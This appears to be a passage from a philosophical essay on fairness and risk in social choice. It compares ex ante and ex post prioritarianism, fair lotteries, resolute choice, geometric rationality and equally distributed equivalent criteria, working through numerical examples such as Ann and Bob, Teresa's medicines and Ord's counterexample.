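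One answer appeals to ex ante Pareto. Both regions expect to gain, so if each cared only about its own expected utility, both would agree to the change. This matters, but the coin was attractive for a different reason. Bob had a complaint under Give to Ann because he got no chance. Nobody has that complaint if the climate stays as it is, so fairness gives no reason to accept the gamble.

Someone who cares about fair chances can answer the climate example by giving fair chances a smaller role. Stefánsson notes that the transfer principle could serve only as a tie-breaker between prospects that offer the same probabilities of the same distributions, regardless of who gets what. Give to Ann and Coin tie because each is certain to leave one person with 4 and one with 0. The climate gamble and the stable climate do not tie, so the principle would not apply to them. But a tie-breaker cannot justify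 giving up any benefit for fairness. If Ann would get 4.1 from an outright gift and the winner of a toss would get only 4, the two prospects no longer tie and the principle does not support the toss.

### Why not toss again?

Suppose the planner tosses the coin and Ann wins. If the planner reapplies the square-root rule, giving Ann the good scores 2 and tossing again scores 2.83. This is true after every toss, so the planner keeps tossing and nobody ever gets the good. Fleurbaey traces versions of this objection to Roger Myerson, John Broome and Peter Hammond. A plain sum of utilities doesn't have this problem. Myerson's *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems* (1981) proves that Pareto optimality and a linearity condition together lead to utilitarianism. Myerson interprets the linearity condition in terms of whether the welfare analysis comes before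 or after the uncertainty is resolved.

The LessWrong essay *On The Independence Axiom* explains Hammond's 1988 result that anyone whose choices in stages have two properties must obey independence. The first property, *dynamic consistency*, means carrying out the plan one made at the start. The second, *consequentialism* in the decision theorists' sense, means choosing at each stage only by what is still possible. A preference for Coin violates independence, so its defender must give up one of these properties.

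Epstein and Segal drop consequentialism. Before a second toss, their planner asks how each option would have looked as part of the original plan, including the half of the plan that did not happen. If the planner tosses again only when Ann wins, Ann's overall chance is a quarter and Bob's is three quarters. Their expected utilities are then 1 and 3, for a score of 2.73 under the square-root rule. Keeping to the first toss scores 2.83, so the planner should give Ann the good.

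Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, give the same answer in terms of benefits. A fair chance is good for Bob even if he loses, but it stays good only if the planner abides by the toss. A second toss would take away part of what the first one gave Ann. The economist Mark Machina defended a similar idea for individuals. He argued that a risk someone has borne is gone because the person has consumed it, but that it is still relevant. Epstein and Segal find the idea even more convincing for society, where respect for the procedure is part of fairness.

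Concern for fair chances also explains why a planner might avoid information, which would otherwise seem strange. A planner who wants to use a coin must decide who gets the good on heads before learning how it landed, because a planner who already knows the result is just picking someone. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this consequence and don't consider it irrational.

Abiding by the toss is harder to defend when the planner could still help the loser. In an example from Epstein and Segal, two people need a single unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and there are two units of money to divide. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and both units together are worth 3. Welfare is the product of the two expected utilities. The best plan is to toss for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7. Giving all the money to the loser would lower both expectations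 to 6.5. Once the first person has won, though, the original plan leaves the two with 12 and 2, a product of 24. Giving the loser all the money would leave them with 10 and 3, a product of 30. A planner who counts past chances must still refuse the loser the extra money. This refusal is consistent with the original plan, which was better for both people before the toss, but the planner has to tell a sick person that the healthy one should keep the money because the toss might have gone the other way.

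### When the choice comes after the toss

The usual argument for ex ante over ex post prioritarianism is that the ex ante version respects ex ante Pareto. Gustafsson (2021) argues in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* that this advantage disappears when a planner chooses after some of the uncertainty is resolved.

The climate numbers illustrate the argument if the planner now chooses after the coin lands. The planner can leave Ann and Bob with 2 each, or give 4.2 to one person and 0 to the other. Ann would get the 4.2 on heads and Bob on tails. With no uncertainty left, equality scores 2.83 under the square-root rule and inequality scores 2.05, so the planner chooses equality either way. Before the toss, each person's expected amount is then 2, whereas it would be 2.1 if the planner chose inequality either way. Gustafsson proves that every strictly concave function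 allows a case like this.

The planner could avoid the loss by choosing a plan before the toss and sticking to it, which decision theorists call *resolute choice*. Gustafsson objects that the verdict then depends on which earlier moment we treat as the starting point. If each agent starts from their own first choice, the problem returns whenever one agent acts after heads and another after tails. If everyone starts from the beginning of time, the planner needs expected utilities for people who might never have existed, and it isn't clear that such people have any.

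Resolute choice also requires the planner to lower Bob from 2 to 0 to raise Ann from 2 to 4.2, with both results known. Gustafsson finds this hard to reconcile with the idea that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The objection is strong against a prioritarian, whose theory starts from that idea. It is weaker against someone who values fair chances for their own sake, who could reasonably say that Bob accepted a good bet and lost. But that person can no longer say that the ex ante formula simply extends our concern for the badly off to cases of risk.

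Defenders of the coin cannot easily dismiss this problem, because Epstein and Segal's answer to the repeated toss is a form of resolute choice. If past chances count when Bob asks for another toss, they also count when he asks to keep his 2.

### Geometric rationality

AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant met the same objections when he proposed *geometric rationality*. A geometrically rational agent calculates each person's expected utility, then combines these across people with a geometric average, which multiplies them instead of adding them. When utilities are positive, maximizing a product is the same as maximizing a sum of logarithms, so this is ex ante prioritarianism with the logarithm as f. For two people with equal weights, it gives the same ranking as the product in the health example. Garrabrant applies it both to groups and to the conflicting preferences of a single person.

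In Garrabrant's example, Alice and Bob are a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. These numbers fit the story:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 2 | 4 | 10 |

If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, the product is 6 for Atlanta and 8 for Boston, so the couple choose Boston. Now suppose Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, where they will certainly move if it comes. They have to choose a fallback in case it doesn't. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 2.2 and Bob 8.4, for a product of 18.48. With Boston, Alice expects 2 and Bob 8.8, for a product of 17.6. They now choose Atlanta, because Bob already does well from the chance of California. Adding the same 80% chance to both options has reversed their ranking, which violates independence.

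The standard objection is that a trader could exploit the couple. If they adopt the plan with Atlanta as the fallback and the job offer doesn't come, the trader could charge them a penny to switch to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because they still give weight to the possible worlds in which Bob got the job, and in those worlds he did very well. Garrabrant calls such agents *updateless*, meaning that they keep caring about possibilities that an observation has ruled out. Like the planner who won't toss again, they judge each step as part of the original plan.

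*On The Independence Axiom* defends this answer on the grounds that the trader can't exploit an agent who keeps to a plan. The essay first claimed the same protection for *sophisticated* choosers, who predict how their preferences will change and plan around them. It was corrected after Elliott Thornley pointed out that such choosers can still end up paying for something they could have kept for free. An agent therefore needs resolve to refuse the trader's offer, because foresight is not enough.

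Several commenters on Garrabrant's proposal thought the couple were making a mistake. One objected that Bob didn't actually get the job and still wants to live in Boston. A promise to Alice might change the options to "Boston with Alice upset" and "Atlanta with Alice content", but an ordinary utility function can represent those options. Another proposed including the job offer in the description of each outcome, so that living in Atlanta after a rejection differs from living there when no offer was ever possible. This is how Broome defends independence, and it raises the same question about which differences we may count.

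One reader suggested that Bob compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which could leave both better off. Garrabrant agreed that if they could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum. The example assumes they can't, which is why it concerns a house and a city rather than something money could easily fix. Another reader thought it more natural to give extra help to whoever had the worse luck. On the numbers above, that is Bob, who loses California and then Boston.

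The discussion also included an older example about two AIs that consider merging. One AI's only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips, and the other's is to fill it with staples. Each succeeds only if its item takes up at least 60% of the accessible universe. A merged AI that maximizes a weighted sum of the two utility functions will put everything into one goal, even if that goal has only a tiny advantage, so an AI that expects its own goal to be dropped has no reason to merge. Both might accept an even lottery between the goals, but an expected-utility maximizer never ranks a lottery above both of its possible outcomes. One commenter proposed tossing a trusted coin first, then building an AI that maximizes only the winner's utility function. Each original AI would get a fair chance, and the new AI would have no reason to toss again.

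## Fairness in the results people end up with

If Bob loses a fair toss, he ends up with nothing, just as he would if the planner had simply picked Ann. An *ex post prioritarian* gives priority to people according to how they fare in each possible result, whatever their chances were beforehand. The planner therefore applies the strictly concave function f to people's utilities in each state instead of to their expectations. For Ann and Bob, the value of a prospect is

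E[f(u) + f(v)]

Suppose again that f is the square root. Split scores √2 + √2, or about 2.83, on heads or tails. Give to Ann scores √4 + √0 = 2 on heads or tails, and so does Coin. Shared gamble scores 4 on heads and 0 on tails, which averages to 2. Split therefore ranks above the other three, which tie.

Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, describe the choice between the two formulas as "the equality of prospects or the prospects for equality". In their example, Janet and John start out equally well off. One policy raises the well-being of either Janet or John by 900, with equal probability, and another raises both by 400. The first policy gives each of them a larger expected gain, 450, but is certain to leave one 900 ahead of the other. An ex post planner may give up 100 units of total well-being to avoid that inequality. Adler and Sanchirico conclude that anyone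 who judges policies only by people's well-being should take the ex post approach.

### Priority and equality

The formula ranks Coin and Shared gamble equally, even though it evaluates results and only Coin is sure to leave Ann and Bob unequal. After applying f, we can add and average in either order, so the formula equals E[f(u)] + E[f(v)]. Each person's term depends only on that person's own chances of reaching each level, and both prospects give each person an even chance of 4 or 0.

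An *ex post egalitarian* also cares how people compare with one another in each state. One simple rule of this kind adds the worst-off person's utility to the total. *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule as a counterexample. Under this rule, Shared gamble scores 12 on heads and 0 on tails, for an average of 6, while Coin scores 4 either way.

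| Prospect | Ex ante prioritarian (square root) | Ex post prioritarian (square root) | Ex post egalitarian (total plus worst-off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Ann | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Coin | 2.83 | 2 | 4 |
| Split | 2.83 | 2.83 | 6 |
| Shared gamble | 2.83 | 2 | 6 |

Derek Parfit, who named the priority view, explained the difference with mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they climb, whether or not anyone is lower down. Similarly, Parfit (2012) says in *Another Defence of the Priority View* that a benefit to Bob matters more if he is badly off, whether or not Ann is better off. Prioritarians therefore avoid the *levelling down objection*. If some people see well and others are partly blind, someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself seems committed to saying that it would be in one way better if everyone went blind. Parfit considers this objection forceful but not decisive.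 The egalitarian rule in the table never favours blinding everyone, because it also counts the total, but the objection still applies because it is to finding anything good in that outcome.

### Deciding with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve defend judging by results with an argument that both prioritarians and egalitarians can use. Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. She can make only one of two medicines and must give it to both children. The equal medicine leaves both with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The risky medicine leaves one with excellent sight (utility 1) and the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65). Each child is equally likely to get the better result, so each one's expected utility from the risky medicine is 0.825. These utilities represent what an ideally rational guardian would choose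 for one child alone, so a guardian who knew no more than Teresa would choose the risky medicine.

The argument against it runs as follows.

1. If Teresa knew which child would do better on the risky medicine, she should choose the equal medicine, whichever child it was.
2. One child will do better on the risky medicine, and the other will do worse than on the equal medicine.
3. So Teresa knows that she would rightly choose the equal medicine if she had full information.
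4. Someone who knows that they would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state should rank them that way now.
5. So Teresa should choose the equal medicine, although each child's expected utility is higher with the risky one.

Step 1 is the moral judgment that helping the child who would otherwise be worse off justifies lowering the total from 1.65 to 1.6. A utilitarian would reject it. Step 4 is the *principle of full information*, which amounts to statewise dominance.

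Teresa might try to justify the risky medicine by telling each child that, given what she knew, it was the best she could do for that child. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that this justification relies on ignorance. Suppose Teresa knew that the risky medicine would favour Adam, but Bill's guardian didn't know this. The guardian would still approve of the medicine, but Teresa could not cite that approval to justify her choice to Bill. If nobody knew which child would benefit but Teresa could easily find out, she ought to do so. In the original case she can't find out, but she can work out that fully informed guardians would disagree, and that the one who objected would be the guardian of the child who would end up worse off.

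The comparison with the ignorant guardian is not exact, because in that variant Teresa would be taking advantage of ignorance she doesn't share, whereas in the original case nobody has the missing information. The original case must therefore rest on step 4, since nothing Teresa might learn would change her choice.

The principle also covers ties. If full information might lead Teresa to prefer one option and would never lead her to prefer the other, she should choose the first. If she would be indifferent in every state, she should be indifferent now. Applying the principle also requires describing outcomes carefully. Someone choosing between a run and watching the Oxford–Cambridge boat race doesn't know who will win, and might not enjoy the race if they did. They should compare the run with watching in suspense as Oxford wins, and with watching in suspense as Cambridge wins.

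### What the principle leaves open

The principle seems to rule out preferring Coin to Give to Ann. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think whether it does depends on what makes lotteries fair. On the *prophylactic* view, a lottery only guards against favouritism, so a planner everyone knows is impartial doesn't need one. On the *distributive* view, an equal chance is an equal share of something valuable, and an unequal result is less unfair if the loser had that chance. If the description of the outcome then includes the chance, as Broome proposed, Coin is better than Give to Ann in both states, so the principle supports choosing Coin. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't choose between the two views. They say that a chance that comes to nothing doesn't improve the loser's life, but that the loser still had a fair chance.

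The distributive view also weakens the case against the risky medicine, because the child who does badly on it had an even chance of excellent sight. Teresa must ask whether equal impairment is at least as good as inequality after a fair chance. If she thinks equal impairment is worse, the principle requires her to choose the risky medicine. So the principle conflicts with ex ante Pareto here only if inequality after a fair gamble is still unfair enough to be no better than equal impairment.

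The principle doesn't always determine what to choose. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would choose the risky medicine if she knew it would restore his sight and the other medicine if she knew it wouldn't, so no single choice is right in both states. The same is true if Adam and Bill are sure to share the same fate, so the principle doesn't settle whether Split is better than Shared gamble. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa may reasonably maximize expected utility in cases like these.

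One objection is that Adam and Bill would both ask for the risky medicine if they were adults with the same information as Teresa. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that respecting people's autonomy requires deferring to them only about choices they have a right to make, and the medicine is Teresa's to give. They concede that if both men had appointed someone to pursue their expected interests, that person would have good reason to do as the men asked.

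This concession matters in the mammogram case because doctors and Task Force members are partly agents of the women they advise, and shouldn't recommend a test that is bad for each woman in expectation. But as public officials, they also have a duty to distribute health fairly. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine moving money from other services into better testing, so that screening is no longer a net burden in expectation. Every woman's overall prospects might be slightly worse than with no screening and no transfer. The Task Force could still have reason to choose this option, because it would prevent many early deaths.

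### When everyone shares the same fate

Ex post prioritarianism goes further than this argument. It ranks Split above Shared gamble, although Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the two. If heads gave each of them 4.2, both would expect 2.1 and prefer the gamble, but it would score only 2.05 under the square-root rule and still rank below Split. The planner would accept the gamble only if heads gave each of them more than 8, whereas Ann and Bob would accept anything above 4. Rejecting a gamble that both of them prefer violates ex ante Pareto, and reducing inequality between them cannot be the reason, because they end up equally well off under either option.

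Gustafsson proves that every strictly concave f leads to this conflict, even with only one person. Because f rises less and less steeply, there are positive numbers δ and ε for which

f(1) − f(1 − δ) > f(1 + δ + ε) − f(1)

The left side is the moral value lost if Alice falls by δ from level 1. The right side is the value gained if she rises by δ + ε, which is a slightly larger change. Now offer her an even chance of each. Her expected utility is 1 + ε/2, so the gamble is better for her than staying at 1. But rearranging the inequality gives

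f(1) > ½f(1 − δ) + ½f(1 + δ + ε)

so the planner turns the gamble down on her behalf. Alice's own dislike of risk cannot justify this, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities already take it into account. The planner is being more cautious with her life than she would be.

The conflict is sharper for *sufficientarians*, who want everyone to have enough and, in the version Adler and colleagues study, give absolute priority to people below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2. Such a sufficientarian would rather everyone have 2 for certain than take a gamble that almost certainly gives everyone 100 but has a tiny chance of giving everyone 1.9.

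Adler and Sanchirico show that every welfare function that favours equality violates ex ante Pareto in some cases when applied ex post. But the conflict need not arise when everyone shares the same fate. Under the rule that adds the worst-off person's utility to the total, Shared gamble with a prize of 4.2 scores 6.3, while Split scores 6. An egalitarian can therefore reject Teresa's risky medicine and still allow Alice her gamble.

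### One person or two

*Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve, 2009) uses one-person cases to argue against the priority view. As Parfit reports the argument, we should favour the worse off when people's interests conflict, but it is reasonable to maximize a person's expected utility when we consider her in isolation, because a gain can compensate for a loss within one life but not for a loss to someone else. If she takes a gamble and loses, we can tell her that we did the best we could for her, and the argument is that prioritarians ignore the force of this justification.

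Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016), in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, put the two kinds of case side by side. They leave the highest figure open, and 85 works as an example:

| Prospect | State 1 (Chelsey, Dave) | State 2 (Chelsey, Dave) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Gamble within one life | 40, 60 | 85, 60 |
| Gamble between two lives | 40, 60 | 60, 85 |

In the gamble within one life, Chelsey takes a risk for her own benefit, and her expected well-being rises to 62.5. In the gamble between two lives, she takes the risk so that Dave may gain, and Dave ends up ahead of her in either state. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think the second gamble is harder to justify. But both gambles produce the same pair of well-being levels in each state, regardless of who has which, so an ex post prioritarian must rank them equally. Under the square-root rule, both are acceptable because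 they score 15.52, slightly more than the safe option's 15.49.

This objection applies to prioritarianism and to the egalitarian rule in the earlier table, because any impartial rule based only on the levels of well-being in each state must rank the two gambles equally. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey therefore count people's expected well-being as well as their final well-being.

Parfit defends the priority view with an example about two people, Tom and Ted. One is very badly off, at a well-being level of 10, and the other is very well off, at 80, but we don't know which is which. We can raise the worse-off person to 20 or the better-off person to 91. Parfit and Otsuka agree that we should help the worse-off person. But if only Tom is involved, and he is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80, Otsuka and Voorhoeve would let us choose the larger expected benefit.

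Parfit objects that the two cases are the same from Tom's point of view. In both, helping at the lower level gives him an expected gain of 5, and helping at the higher level gives him 5.5. If we choose the larger expected gain and Tom turns out to be at 10, he can complain that we failed to help him when he was badly off. Otsuka agrees that when Ted is involved, we cannot answer this complaint by citing Tom's better expectation. Parfit asks why we could give that answer when Ted is absent.

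This is a good reply to the claim that the cases differ in the justification we can offer Tom, since we can offer him the same one in both. But the cases do differ under the principle of full information. When Ted is involved, we would help the badly off person whatever we learned. When only Tom is involved, we would choose the smaller benefit if we learned that he was at 10, and the larger one if we learned that he was at 80.

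Parfit argues that if an effect is better when it is certain, we should also favour it when it is only likely, just as an even chance of saving ten lives is better than an even chance of saving five. But this comparison doesn't settle Tom's case, because trying to save the ten is never the worse choice, while each way of helping Tom would be worse in one of the two states. The prioritarian must still show that a benefit matters less morally when the person is better off, even when the only trade-off is within one life. Otsuka and Voorhoeve deny this.

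Parfit also points out that there are usually other people besides Tom. If most of them are at 50, raising Tom from 10 to 20 reduces the inequality between him and them, so an egalitarian may agree with the prioritarian. Otsuka and Voorhoeve set other people aside to isolate the disagreement. We therefore learn more from their argument about why benefits to the badly off matter than about what to do in most real cases.

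Other cases with only one person seem to favour the priority view. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey imagine helping a couple move before they have their only child, who is equally likely to be a girl or a boy. In one place, the child will have a well-being of 60 either way. In the other, a girl will have 40 and a boy 80. They think we should choose the first place. A prioritarian can explain this easily, but an egalitarian cannot simply object to inequality between the girl and the boy, because only one of them will exist. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue that a more complex egalitarian theory supports the same choice.

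### Ord's counterexample

Ord (2015), in *A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism*, argues that ex post prioritarianism can favour an option that is worse for everyone in expectation and also more unequal. The example involves a fair coin and two people:

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal but risky | 4, 4 | 100, 100 | 52, 52 |
| Unequal but safe | 36, 49 | 36, 49 | 36, 49 |

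If f is the square root, the equal prospect scores 4 on heads and 20 on tails, for an average of 12. The unequal prospect scores 6 + 7 = 13 either way, so the planner chooses it.

A similar example exists for every strictly concave f. It needs four increasing levels a, b, c and d for which b + c is less than a + d, but f(b) + f(c) is greater than f(a) + f(d). For logarithms, the levels 1, 4, 8 and 16 work. In one prospect, the two people share a gamble between a and d. In the other, one gets b and the other gets c for certain. The result occurs because the curve in f makes the planner averse to risk as well as to unequal distributions, and here the aversion to risk is stronger.

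Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug replied that prioritarians place no intrinsic weight on inequality, so it is unclear why this should trouble them more than any other violation of ex ante Pareto. In *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, Alexandrie (2023) objects that this reply would excuse too much. Utilitarians are criticized for preferring a total slightly above 2, all going to one person, to 1 for each of two people, and they could dismiss that complaint too by saying that they don't care about distribution. Ord's demand also doesn't beg the question against prioritarians as Adler and Holtug define them, because Alexandrie proves that they can meet it, and still obey expected utility theory, if they convert each outcome into its equally distributed equivalent before averaging.

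Ord says that there is little to recommend the unequal option. A prioritarian can at least say that it spares two people an even chance of ending up at 4, but both of them would rather take that chance, so this defence persuades only someone who has already given up ex ante Pareto. Ord also raises a problem for people who became prioritarians because they liked equal distributions and wanted to avoid the levelling down objection. They might accept lower expectations for everyone in order to get more equality, but the unequal option lowers everyone's expectations and is also less equal.

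### Independence from people whose prospects do not change

Adler and colleagues derive ex post prioritarianism from five conditions on how society ranks prospects for three or more people. The first two apply when there is no risk. A change that benefits someone and harms nobody is an improvement, and so is a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one that doesn't reverse their positions. Third, society's ranking has no sudden jumps. Fourth, it maximizes the expected value of some welfare function. The fifth condition, *prospect independence of the unconcerned*, applies when some people have the same utility in every state whichever of two prospects we choose. The ranking of those prospects then doesn't depend on what those utilities are.

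A ranking meets all five conditions exactly when it is ex post prioritarian. Without risk, independence and the other conditions imply that society adds up some function g of each person's utility. With risk, expected utility theory would still let society apply a further function to that sum before averaging over states. Independence requires this further function to be a straight line. If it curved downwards, a benefit to Ann would count for more in a state where Bob had little than in one where he had a lot. If a coin toss decided the state, whether Ann should receive the benefit on heads or on tails would then depend on which side gave Bob more, even though Bob's prospect is the same whichever we choose for Ann. The condition on transfers makes g strictly concave.

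Adler and colleagues defend independence by pointing out that the population includes everyone who ever lives. If archaeologists discovered that Cleopatra had been ill and miserable, that should not affect today's policies. This example most directly supports a weaker axiom, which covers only unaffected people who bear no risk and is not enough to prove the theorem. But if a planner doesn't know how Cleopatra fared, her utility also differs between states, and it still seems irrelevant to today's policies.

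Independence has a cost, however, because it conflicts with two other principles. *Pareto indifference for equal risk* says that if everyone faces the same risk as everyone else in each of two prospects, and everyone's expected utility is the same in both, the prospects are equally good. The *ex post equalization principle* says that it is better to share each state's total equally. The four prospects show how the conflict arises:

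1. Pareto indifference for equal risk makes Shared gamble as good as Split. It is also as good as a reversed Shared gamble, which pays both people on tails.
2. Equalization makes Split better than Coin, so Shared gamble is better than Coin.
3. Shared gamble and Coin differ only in whether Bob receives his 4 on heads or on tails. Ann receives hers on heads in both.
4. By independence, paying Bob on heads must still be better if Ann receives her 4 on tails. That makes a reversed Coin, which pays Bob on heads and Ann on tails, better than the reversed Shared gamble.
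5. But equalization makes Split better than the reversed Coin too, and Split is as good as the reversed Shared gamble, which contradicts step 4.

A utilitarian avoids the contradiction by rejecting equalization. An ex post prioritarian rejects Pareto indifference even when everyone faces the same risk. An egalitarian who accepts Pareto indifference in that case must reject independence.

Adler and colleagues argue that independence also respects individuals' own evaluations in a way. Moving Bob's 4 from heads to tails leaves his chances unchanged and doesn't affect Ann, so they think the move should make no moral difference and Coin and Shared gamble should tie. An egalitarian can agree that neither person has a personal interest in the move and still object to it, because Ann and Bob would then always end up unequal instead of equal.

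## Criteria that try to satisfy both demands

Ex post prioritarians rank Split above Shared gamble because their curved function makes them cautious even when Ann and Bob are certain to end up equal. Fleurbaey proposes a criterion that drops this caution but keeps the aversion to unequal results. In each state, the planner finds the *equally distributed equivalent*, the utility level that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. The planner then takes the expected value of these levels. For two people with utilities u and v and a strictly concave function f, the equivalent is

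e(u, v) = f⁻¹(½f(u) + ½f(v))

where f⁻¹ reverses f and so turns moral value back into utility. If f is the square root, "Ann 4, Bob 0" has an equivalent of 1, because the average of √4 and √0 is 1, and 1 squared is 1.

| Prospect | Equivalent on heads | Equivalent on tails | Expected equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Split | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shared gamble | 4 | 0 | 2 |

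When Ann and Bob have the same utility, that utility is the equivalent, whatever the shape of f. So if a gamble always leaves everyone equal, its score is each person's expected utility. If the prize rises to 4.2, Shared gamble scores 2.1 and beats Split, as Ann and Bob would both prefer. Coin with the same prize scores only 1.05. One person gets 4.2 and the other gets 0 however the coin lands, so the planner judges Coin by that inequality, as an ex post prioritarian would. The criterion also reverses the ranking in Ord's example, where the equal but risky prospect now scores 52 and the unequal but safe one scores 42.25.

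Coin and Give to Ann still tie. Fleurbaey sets aside Diamond's objection by assuming, as Broome does, that the utilities already include whatever matters about the fairness of the procedure.

### Deriving the criterion

Fleurbaey's first theorem uses three conditions. One is statewise dominance. Another, *Pareto for no risk*, says that when nothing is uncertain, an outcome that is better for everyone is better. The last, *Pareto for equal risk*, applies ex ante Pareto only to prospects that leave everyone equally well off in every state. If society's ranking also has no sudden jumps, these conditions imply that it ranks prospects by their expected equivalents. The proof has three steps:

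1. By Pareto for no risk, raising everyone's utility is always an improvement, so only one equal level can be as good as a given distribution. This level is the equivalent.
2. Replace the distribution in each state with its equivalent for everyone. Each state is as good as before, so by dominance the whole prospect is too. Coin, for example, becomes a certain 1 for each person.
3. Everyone now shares the same fate, and each person's expected utility is the expected value of the equivalents. Pareto for equal risk says that the prospect with the higher value is better.

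Harsanyi had to assume that society maximizes an expected value, whereas this theorem derives the expected value from the individuals and uses dominance to extend it to unequal prospects. The theorem doesn't determine how much society should dislike inequality, so even a utilitarian can meet all three conditions, by using average utility as the equivalent. Ex ante prioritarians violate dominance, and additive ex post prioritarians violate Pareto for equal risk.

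Someone might reject Pareto for equal risk because bad luck that strikes everyone at once is a catastrophe, and avoiding it should take priority over almost everything else. Fleurbaey suspects that this intuition comes from concern for the generations who might then never exist. The theorem already counts those generations' losses, because its population includes everyone who matters.

### Weighting by rank

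The square-root version matches people's own attitudes to risk only when everyone is equally well off in every state. Suppose Ann has 9 for certain, and Bob can have either 2 for certain or an even chance of 4.2 or 0. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value for Bob (2.1), and he will be worse off than Ann whatever happens. But the gamble scores 4.31 and the safe option 4.87, so the planner would choose the safe option.

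Fleurbaey's *ex post generalized Gini* criteria avoid this by weighting positions instead of curving utilities. In each state, the worst-off position gets the largest weight, and better positions get progressively smaller ones. The rule from the previous section that adds the worst-off person's utility to the total belongs to this family, with weights of 2 and 1. Dividing its scores by 3 turns them into equivalents, which are 4.4 for Bob's gamble and 4.33 for his safe option. Bob is in the worse position either way, so his utility always has the same weight and the planner ranks the options by his expected utility.

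These criteria satisfy a stronger Pareto condition, which covers every prospect in which people keep the same order in all states. Fleurbaey proves that this condition, together with dominance, impartiality and continuity, requires fixed weights for each position. The reason is the same as in Harsanyi's proof. While the order stays fixed, only the expected utility of each position can matter, which rules out curvature. The conditions don't determine how large the weights are, and a planner who dislikes inequality gives better positions smaller weights.

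*Ex post leximin* is the extreme case. It compares prospects by the expected utility of the worst-off position and uses the next-worst position only to break ties. Different people may occupy a position in different states. Under Coin, Bob is worst off on heads and Ann is worst off on tails, so the worst-off position has an expected utility of 0, although each person has an expected utility of 2.

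### People who face no risk

Inequality-averse versions of the criterion have the drawback that the evaluation of one person's risk can depend on the welfare of people it doesn't affect. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, give the example of Robinson Crusoe, who wants to climb a tree but might fall. If Robinson will be worse off than Friday whether or not he falls, or better off either way, a planner who uses leximin has no objection. But if he will be better off than Friday when he succeeds and worse off when he falls, the climb may lower the expected utility of the worst-off position, even if Friday is on the other side of the island and unaffected.

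The rule with weights of 2 and 1 has the same feature. Suppose Ann can have a utility of 2 for certain or an even chance of 4.2 or 0. If Bob's utility is fixed at 5 or at 0, the planner lets her gamble. If it is fixed at 2, the planner refuses, because the gamble scores 1.7 and the safe option scores 2.

Anyone who ranks Shared gamble above Coin cares whether Ann and Bob win together, so their ranking must depend to some extent on unaffected people. But this reason doesn't justify dependence on people whose utility is fixed. Fleurbaey observes that in real life only the dead face no risk, so Cleopatra's misery could affect today's policies. The planner could leave the dead out, but then the evaluation would depend on when it was made, which Fleurbaey considers a deep failure of rationality.

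It is tempting to add a condition for such cases. Suppose some people share the same risk, all of them expect to gain, and everyone else's utility is fixed and unaffected. Surely taking the risk is an improvement. Fleurbaey shows that this condition, combined with dominance, rules out aversion to inequality:

| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Split | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
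| Ann gambles alone | 4.1, 2 | 0.1, 2 |
| Both gamble | 2.9, 2.9 | 0.9, 0.9 |

Ann gambling alone is better than Split, because she expects 2.1 and Bob is unaffected. Split is better than both gambling, because each of them would expect only 1.9. So Ann gambling alone must be better than both gambling. But a planner who dislikes inequality may prefer 2.9 each to 4.1 for Ann and 2 for Bob, and 0.9 each to 0.1 for Ann and 2 for Bob. Dominance then implies that both gambling is better than Ann gambling alone, which contradicts the earlier ranking. A planner with a weaker dislike of inequality faces the same contradiction if we change the numbers by less than 0.1.

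The general result is a return to a weighted sum of utilities. If Ann alone takes a risk, the condition makes it as good as giving her its expected value for certain. The equivalent must therefore be a straight-line function of Ann's utility when Bob's is fixed, and of Bob's when Ann's is fixed. This leaves only

e(u, v) = k + αu + βv + γuv

But if both have x, the equivalent must be x, so k and γ are zero and the weights α and β add up to 1. Harsanyi's conclusion therefore follows from weaker premises than he used, because society's preferences need only satisfy dominance, not expected utility theory, and the Pareto condition covers far fewer cases.

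A planner might require only that the *level* of a person's fixed utility not affect how options are ranked. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that, given dominance, impartiality, continuity and the two limited Pareto conditions, only the utilitarian average and a family of multiplicative rules meet this requirement. The simplest multiplicative rule, for positive utilities, is the expected value of the geometric mean, √(uv) for two people. (Garrabrant's rule takes the geometric mean of expected values instead.) Bob's fixed utility multiplies every option's score by the same number, so its level cannot change the ranking. His presence still matters, because if Ann can have 2 for certain or an even chance of 3.2 or 1, a planner responsible for her alone would choose the gamble, but a planner responsible for both would refuse it, whatever Bob's utility. How much inequality aversion these rules allow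 depends on the range of possible utilities, and it is quite limited if utility can be any positive number.

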